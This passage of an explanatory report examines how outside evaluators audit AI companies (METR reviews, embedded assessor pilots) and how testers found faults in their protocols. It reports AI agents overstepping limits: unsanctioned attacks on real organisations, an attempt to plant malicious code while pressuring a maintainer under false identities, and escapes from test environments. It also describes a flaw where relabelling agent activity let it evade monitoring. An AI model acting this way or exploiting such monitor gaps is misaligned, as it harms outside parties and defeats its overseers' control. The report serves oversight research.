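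The organisation drew up a plan to fix the faults, redesigned its transport around containers that fit into aircraft, and tested the changes in three smaller exercises in 2012 and 2013. In November and December 2014 it held a second full exercise near the Dead Sea in Jordan, which stood in for another invented country, Maridia. The inspectors brought about 150 tonnes of equipment and used 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty permits.

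This sequence is a good model for an AI testing body. A large exercise showed how parts of the inspection process failed when used together, smaller ones let the organisers fix and retest those parts with fewer resources, and another large one tested the whole process again. But the organisers could not set off a nuclear bomb, so they had to simulate much of the evidence, and simulated evidence has the same limits as seeded faults.

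Other groups rehearse inspections for treaties that don't yet exist. Since 2007, Britain and Norway have practised letting inspectors into highly sensitive nuclear sites. UKNI (2012), a report from their joint project, describes a second exercise, which followed one in Norway in 2009 and examined how the host's security measures affect an inspection. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a trial of procedures for confirming that a storage site contains no nuclear weapons. These exercises give negotiators tested procedures to start from.

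### A power that nobody has used

No country had requested a challenge inspection by August 2002, more than five years after the chemical weapons treaty took effect, and none appears to have taken place since. Even when investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining the treaty, member countries relied on specially created missions instead of a challenge inspection.

Tucker lists at least eight countries that had held trial challenge inspections by 2002, including Britain, India, Pakistan and the United States. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, which Iran denied, but had never asked for an inspection. Tucker suggests that countries hold back partly because a request could expose intelligence sources and the accused country might retaliate with a request of its own.

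The OPCW's voting rules are not the obstacle to challenge inspections. Once a member requests one, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote to stop it within 12 hours. An inspection under the test ban treaty would be harder to start, because at least 30 of its council's 51 members would have to approve it.

Rehearsals had made challenge inspections more practical, but still no government was willing to request one. That doesn't prove the power is useless, since it may have deterred some countries from cheating, and others may have settled their suspicions privately. But Tucker reports that some officials and outside analysts fear a power nobody uses will lose its credibility.

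Using an inspection power can also reveal weaknesses that rehearsals miss. The IAEA already had the right to demand special inspections at undeclared sites, and its Board reaffirmed that right in February 1992. A year later, the IAEA demanded access to two suspicious sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA had been right to be suspicious, but it could not force North Korea to admit its inspectors.

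An oversight body can rely less on political courage by choosing some surprise inspections at random, so that nobody has to make an accusation first. Greco similarly suggests that random selection would make inspections of chemical plants less confrontational. The OPCW already uses software to help choose which ordinary chemical plants to inspect. These inspections take place every year, and in 2005 inspectors spent 1,272 working days at such plants. The OPCW has not yet carried out the kind of inspection that requires an accusation. The comparison is imperfect, because the ordinary plants are declared and the stakes are lower.

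## What did the first outside risk assessments of AI companies reveal about the process?

Between October 2025 and October 2026, METR ran a series of trials in which it either assessed the risks from AI companies' models or reviewed a company's own assessment. Because each company could refuse to take part, it had a lot of influence over the terms. The trials showed that outside reviewers can catch honest mistakes made by a cooperative company, but provided very little evidence that the same procedure would catch a company trying to deceive its reviewers.

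### Anthropic's practice run in 2025

In the first trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) said they were practising for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. They examined sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own researchers and one by METR.

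METR agreed with the conclusion, but it only judged Anthropic's argument and did not build its own case. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process, which took about ten weeks. A small METR team read the unredacted draft and questioned Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would rest on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a relevant ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing suspicious thoughts in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such a penalty would make innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of innocent aims.

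Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. One of the five answers on which METR requested more detail was therefore unreliable, even though Anthropic was apparently trying to help. A reviewer who accepted the checklist as it stood would have missed this.

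METR had to take much of the rest on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model than into earlier ones, even though the report's argument depended partly on the models being similar. It also had no independent way to check Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported a relevant breach of its safety policy.

METR tried to test the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew that an answer was false, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew, and 20 would have an 88% chance of reaching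 at least one (1 − 0.9^20). That person would also have to be willing to speak up. When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the process.

METR's review also served partly as an edit of Anthropic's report. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, mostly because Anthropic had fixed issues in the meantime. The fixes improved the report, but readers could no longer see many of METR's original objections, although METR did disclose the counts.

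Anthropic's internal reviewers examined the same report as METR, so the two-team method could have estimated how many problems both teams had missed. But Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR started, which probably helped METR's work but meant that the two lists of problems were no longer independent. METR could have made the comparison possible with almost no extra work by writing down its own objections before reading the draft.

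METR was more useful for checking the redactions. Anthropic marked every place where it had removed text from its report, and METR, which had seen the originals, judged whether the stated reasons were fair and whether the missing text mattered. METR thought the redactions were reasonable but asked Anthropic to summarise some of the missing evidence about differences between models, which Anthropic did. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. The two sides understood that this review was only to prevent leaks, but the understanding was informal.

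### One report on four companies

METR wanted to do more than comment on documents companies had written. Its *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, at regular intervals, and combine the results into public reports on the industry. The plan covers companies instead of single models because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. A review tied to a product launch would then come too late or not happen at all.

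The first trial of this plan, the Frontier Risk Report, covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made these deployments highly robust.

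This was an improvement on the 2025 review because METR could run its own tests on the models instead of relying only on the companies' answers. This is closer to the kind of investigation Cotra has called for. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the broader access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

METR also openly acknowledged the pilot's weaknesses, and wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". The most serious weakness was that a company could withdraw for any reason, without METR telling anyone, until the company approved the use of its non-public information. Because the private reports came before that approval, a company could apparently read an alarming report about itself and then withdraw.

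Withdrawals could distort the result. If one company in five received an alarming private report, and half of those companies withdrew while all the others stayed, only one in nine companies in the public report would have alarming findings. METR could describe the remaining companies accurately and still make the industry look safer than it was. Nobody outside the pilot can tell whether any company left. METR could fix much of this by announcing at the start how many companies had joined, even without naming them.

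The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it admitted was subjective. The report does not mention that several details supporting its main claims were removed. These omissions made it less vivid but not less accurate, though readers cannot tell how many there were. Anthropic's 2025 report had been more transparent about redactions because it marked each one.

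The need to stay on good terms with the companies also influenced what METR wrote. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Dropping weak claims is normal editing, but only METR can know whether it would have dropped a flattering claim with equally thin evidence. Without comparisons, readers can learn that safeguards vary in quality but not which company has the worst ones, so they can't put pressure on that company.

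METR can't repeat the exercise unless the companies give it access again, so it faces a milder version of the pressure on Gujarat's auditors. METR stands by its conclusions. The concessions were probably worth making to get four competitors into a process with no established template, but they would be much harder to justify in an audit that governments or the public relied on.

### Reviews that came after the release

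While the four-company pilot was under way, METR kept reviewing Anthropic's own reports. In March 2026 it reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the report as Anthropic first released it and another of a revised draft (METR, 2026), so readers could see which criticisms had led to changes, unlike in 2025.

Private information still settled some of the disagreements. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks an issue as "resolved by private correspondence" where Anthropic's answers persuaded METR to drop it. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR had a significant concern about whether training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, but downgraded it to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results from its scan of those tasks. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks,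 although its staff had done a basic check of those.

Labelling these cases is better than silently deleting them, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. The correspondence did reveal some weaknesses to the public, including Anthropic's admission to METR that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's abilities. That made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

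METR's next review, published in May, was the most critical of the early ones. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%.

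Five employees at first gave other answers. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that people may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in such follow-ups. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong here, but it had seen only summaries. Anthropic also seems to have followed up only with people who gave worrying answers, so anyone who had been mistakenly reassuring had no similar chance to reconsider.

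One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review and recommended that readers use that version, even though it expected Anthropic to correct the count. METR found these problems because Anthropic had shared the survey questions and details of the follow-ups. It might have missed most of them if it had seen only the summary of results.

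METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating any risky field of research. That public use is reasonable evidence, but it wasn't available before the release. If the review had been a condition of release, METR would have needed much more information from Anthropic, or might have had to disagree.

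The schedule was also a weakness. METR began work on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. Nine weeks is fast for a careful review, but a stronger model can appear in that time. The conclusions covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model.

Anthropic could also veto the May review. METR explained the veto by saying that they were "still piloting the review process". Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which made the veto less dangerous because people could at least have asked why if the review had never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to give companies a right to redact but no general veto.

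The veto still applied in October, when METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August report that covered misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, and they expected different terms in future. They called their review relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas in March METR had also put questions to the company.

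A report can mislead through what it leaves out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the August document moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". A reviewer who reads only the internal version can see what the company removed before publication, but not what its staff never wrote down.

### Which flaws later rounds fixed

| Flaw | Where it appeared | What happened later |
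|---|---|---|
| The reviewer relies on the company's answers | 2025 review | Partly fixed in the four-company pilot, where METR tested internal models itself; the October 2026 review used one company document |
| Too few employee interviews to check those answers | 2025 review | No clear fix in the later document reviews |
| The company fixes problems before readers see them | 2025 review | Fixed in March and May 2026, when METR published reviews of both versions |
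| The company can block publication | Anthropic reviews, including May and October 2026 | Absent from the four-company pilot |
| Companies can leave without anyone knowing | Four-company pilot | Not retested; in spring 2026 METR could disclose that its review of Anthropic was under way |
| Readers don't know how much companies redacted | Four-company pilot | Partly fixed for Anthropic in November 2026, when METR could disclose redactions and whether they mattered |
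| METR omits some unflattering claims and avoids comparisons | Four-company pilot | Not retested |
| The review arrives after the model is in use | Spring 2026 reviews | Not fixed; in November 2026 METR was judging Anthropic's models as of 15 July |

Most of the progress came in the reviews of Anthropic, because METR reviewed the company repeatedly. That progress did not always carry over from one review to the next, as October's narrower evidence shows. None of the trials appears to have included deliberately planted errors to test the reviewers. METR caught a wrong answer in 2025 and a miscounted one in 2026, but nobody knows how many similar errors it missed.

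METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. Its list of publications, *Updates*, contains no second industry-wide report up to 5 November, and its homepage did not feature one in early December. METR has instead looked more deeply at single companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Addressing the problems in the four-company pilot will require another round with several companies, and it is unclear whether all four would take part again if they could no longer withdraw without this being announced.

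## How are embedded evaluators being tried out inside AI companies?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their offices and onto their internal systems. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees', while OpenAI agreed to narrower pilots with four organisations. METR published its first major assessment of Anthropic under the new approach on 5 November. The assessment was heavily redacted, but METR could still tell readers that important evidence was missing.

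### What evaluators can find from inside

Two earlier trials show why evaluators want to work inside AI companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The software monitored only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's activity a different label, which made the software much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, and someone testing the public version of Claude could not have found it.

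The other trial followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days but needed six, partly because the first set of transcripts was incomplete. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

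Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### The model from banking, and the September pledges

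Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps supervisors permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant. A resident inspector learns what an ordinary day looks like, and the company can't tidy up before the inspector arrives because the inspector is already there. But the inspector may become too friendly with the staff. To limit this kind of risk, US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work with a bank they supervised.

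The analogy with bank examiners is imperfect because examiners have a legal right to be inside the bank, whereas AI evaluators have only the rights the company grants them, so the company can send them away.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators, and promised them desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised employee-like access that month. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, according to Charnock and colleagues. Several companies also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord later in September.

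### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced new access for six METR staff on 15 October. They received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto publication.

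This is a clear improvement over the METR review published that same month, which Anthropic could still veto. OpenAI had similar control in June, when its communications and legal team had to approve a post by METR (2026) about a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI approved the post even though METR had detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. That is only mildly reassuring, since OpenAI could have blocked a worse report.

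In its other big partnership, by contrast, Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code.

So Accenture has at least two reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly, but says neither exists yet. That may be a fair excuse for paying Accenture directly in a pilot, but doing so recreates the arrangement that encouraged false reports in Gujarat.

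The sums involved make this a lasting problem. One billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If both companies spend what they expect to, an evaluator they pay could soon have far more staff than METR. But Anthropic gives METR more access and more freedom to publish than it gives its other evaluators.

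### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the main terms for Apollo Research and Transluce with those for METR at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and workspace | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents |
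| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff approval | – | OpenAI approves in advance which of its employees Apollo may question freely | OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff in advance |
| Payment | METR takes no funding from AI companies | – | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
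| Publication | No veto; METR can disclose redactions and whether they mattered | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Escalation of disputes | – | – | First to an OpenAI contact, then to executives and a board committee |

Apollo's pilot is the largest of the OpenAI trials with a published size. If all six people work full-time for four months, they will put in 24 person-months. By comparison, a single METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring in March.

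The pilot follows a design that Apollo Research proposed two weeks after the September pledges. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to publicly verify or disprove specific safety claims made by a developer. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings in its decisions.

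At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, which means a model covertly undermining its developer's attempts to align or control it or its successors:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

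These claims partly answer Ajeya Cotra's objection that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague to check. A single well-documented attempt at subversion would disprove the third claim, but proving it is much harder. If Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal jobs, recognises every attempt and finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, or 1,000 attempts per million jobs.

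The third claim also depends on the fourth, because clean records are much weaker evidence if a model can plan subversion without leaving recognisable traces in its reasoning. Apollo sensibly intends to cover both claims and the claim about tests in one report. A separate report will cover training.

METR has a different job at OpenAI, which is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR can sample versions of the model from different stages of the run, read records of its behaviour and set its own priorities. Choosing the largest run is a good rule because it leaves OpenAI little room to pick one with unusually few problems, but METR could still miss a problem that arose only in a smaller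 run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring systems again.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its main task is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work could make models safer, but a successful Goodfire pilot would be weak evidence that outside oversight works. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have turned it down.

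### What employees tell the assessors

Employees can tell an assessor where to look. Under OpenAI's rules, however, Apollo can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or if Apollo can establish the same fact independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two days in October. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo needs other evidence, such as the system's logs. Without that evidence, Apollo can only tell readers that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

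There are decent reasons for such a rule. The engineer might be wrong, for example by confusing a two-day outage with planned maintenance. Companies also worry about lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, so an assessor's notes might not stay private either. The right to report a refusal should discourage OpenAI from refusing without a good reason.

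The restrictions on who may talk to the assessors are harder to defend. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint about management would therefore have good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic, by contrast, let METR contact staff privately in 2025.

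Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots".

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally. But both routes go through the company. If the assessors record every request and OpenAI's answer, the pilot can at least show whether the routes work, though not how many employees never came forward.

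### Findings about models the public cannot use

Transluce will examine OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. OpenAI will let Transluce study at least one model that exists only inside the company, but Transluce may not publish results about any such model, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

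This rule removes much of what embedding was supposed to add. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, were being tested internally. If Transluce found deception in 0.5% of tests of a released model and 8% of tests of an internal one, its public report could include the first figure but not the second, and a reader might conclude that OpenAI's models rarely deceive.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would see both figures because it will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. The committee could therefore hold OpenAI to account internally, if it reads the report and is willing to act. The public would have to infer from OpenAI's later behaviour whether the committee had acted.

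OpenAI could protect its product plans without going this far. For example, it could let Transluce publish the figure without naming the model or describing its other abilities. Competitors would learn very little about how to build the model from a rate of 8%.

Transluce has an unusually useful right to ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the answers affected its conclusions. A conventional audit report might mention only the records the auditors saw. Listing the refusals also lets readers judge how well the access arrangement worked. Transluce plans to document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

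### The first test of the redaction terms

In its November assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the key evidence behind them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace might help others do the same. But a company would also want to hide such an account for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

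METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says this table and other notes in the report cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted.

This right to describe redactions makes the reports that carry a warning more honest, and it also makes the reports without one more trustworthy. Suppose companies remove something important from half of all assessments. If assessors may not mention the removals, a report that looks complete has a 50% chance of missing something important. If they always mention them, a report without a warning has no such gap. If they can mention them only 80% of the time, 60 of every 100 reports carry no warning, and ten of those 60, or about 17%, have an important gap.

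Readers who see only the published evidence might think METR reached its conclusions on little evidence. If a warning says that important material was redacted, those readers know that METR saw more, and a regulator or board knows what to ask for. Companies may also redact less if they know that each important cut will be visible.

Even with the redactions described, no other outside team can for now check METR's interpretation of the hidden evidence. This matters more because the evidence is ambiguous. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about parts of it. A second team would probably reach the same answer as METR if the evidence were a simple count, but it might disagree about evidence this ambiguous.

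Even without the evidence, the assessment raised concern among researchers about how close the leading companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI without human help, and some people called for new regulation, according to NPR. In a review published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a statement Anthropic could have blocked under the old terms.

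### Is METR independent enough?

A month before METR's team moved into Anthropic, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too little independence, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke.

On independence, Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who are generally considered to have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

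METR's published work is the best reply to this part of the argument, because an evaluator simply doing favours for friends would not have called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, as METR (2026) did in its May review. Still, METR agreed in both May and November that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen it tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to use. Friendship might matter more in that case than in a dispute about survey methods.

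Rules on conflicts of interest could reduce the problem without excluding everyone who knows someone at a lab, which would leave very few qualified people. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose conflicts, and suggest that the evaluators' own colleagues who do not work at the company periodically review the embedded team's findings. They also cite minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, under which evaluators keep full editorial control and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result. METR and Transluce come fairly close to meeting these conditions, apart from the limits on what they can publish. Accenture is a paid contractor and Anthropic's largest Claude Code customer, so it would probably not meet the condition on commercial ties.

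Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally and can presumably end it the same way. A company that threw out its evaluators would get bad publicity, and that may be enough to protect them in ordinary circumstances. That protection is much less certain if they are about to delay a product worth billions. Charnock and colleagues suggest referring serious or unresolved concerns to an oversight body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to a government if other mechanisms fail. METR would then not have to rely on Anthropic's management alone, although the government would need the power to act.

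### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

OpenAI's pilots do not provide the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. Transluce says this about its own pilot. Mowshowitz agrees and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. Von Arx asked NPR's readers to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

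Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the programme on X, writing that the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for checking important safety claims. A company spokesperson said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time.

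Someone checking one claim about one training run does not need to read every message in the company, and a narrow trial is a sensible way to find problems with laptops, permissions and contracts. But evaluators with a narrow scope can answer only the questions that they and OpenAI thought of in advance. The METR employee who found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring needed enough freedom to notice something nobody had asked about. A fixed end date is also limiting, because an assessor who notices something odd in week five of a six-week pilot has little time to pursue it. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

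Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots, because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody forced it to, and he hopes they will lead to what Altman promised. Whether they will may become clearer fairly soon. Transluce's six weeks end around mid-January 2027, and it has agreed with OpenAI that it intends to follow up early that year with a more complete assessment and broader access, though they have not yet settled the details. If the second agreement still forbids Transluce to publish anything about internal-only models, it will be hard to explain the restriction by saying that the exercise is new.

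## How do AI testing bodies find faults in their own protocols?

In late July 2026, AI agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute learned from this that its testing protocol was unsafe, and it paused its riskiest tests for about two months to fix the faults. Other testers found similar faults that summer by searching old records, and some learned of weaknesses only when outsiders pointed them out.

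### What happened in July 2026

The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent must, for example, find a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the agents had open internet access and that the institute had switched off the filters developers normally use to block cyberattacks. Testers who wanted to measure a model's full abilities commonly did this.

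| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

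The agents took these actions between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the problem had gone unnoticed for up to three days. The alert also depended on the agent choosing an unusual route. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the institute might have learned of the attack much later, perhaps from the maintainer.

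### Faults in the test

UK AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The institute had itself found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, which could have prompted a review. A stage gate could have used that measurement, for instance by suspending internet access after each doubling until someone justified it again.

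Nobody was watching the runs live. General security monitoring detected the traffic only afterwards and raised the alert. Monitoring built for this test could have flagged or blocked the agents' actions sooner.

Some of the tasks were also misconfigured. In several runs, the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. The institute thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but this is only part of the explanation, because agents also broke rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. The instructions did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone, because the institute had not thought this necessary for models that had been through alignment training.

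UK AISI had a warning from an earlier cyber test, which staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. It published an account of that test on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action. The model had run code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The case already combined an unsolvable task with an internet connection, which the agent misused. The institute understood the incident well enough to write about it, but still ran the next test with open internet access and no live monitoring.

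The institute had also been testing its own defences. In March it released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which testers run them. In April it reported a test of what an agent could learn about its surroundings from inside a sandbox. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity. These trials were sensible but concentrated on the sandbox. In July no agent tried to break out, because the institute had already given the agents all the internet access they needed.

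### Similar faults at other testers

Two days after the institute's alert, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had searched its old test records and found three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. It later counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. The partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly left it connected to the internet.

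UK AISI's policy of requiring a justification for internet access would not have prevented these incidents, because nobody had decided to grant access. A simpler check that might have prevented them is for staff to try to reach an outside website from the test machine before each test, and cancel the run if they succeed.

In a larger search, Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. The known incidents served as a small set of seeded faults, but finding all four shows only that the search detects more than about 47% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. Even this estimate assumes that the search was not designed around those four cases.

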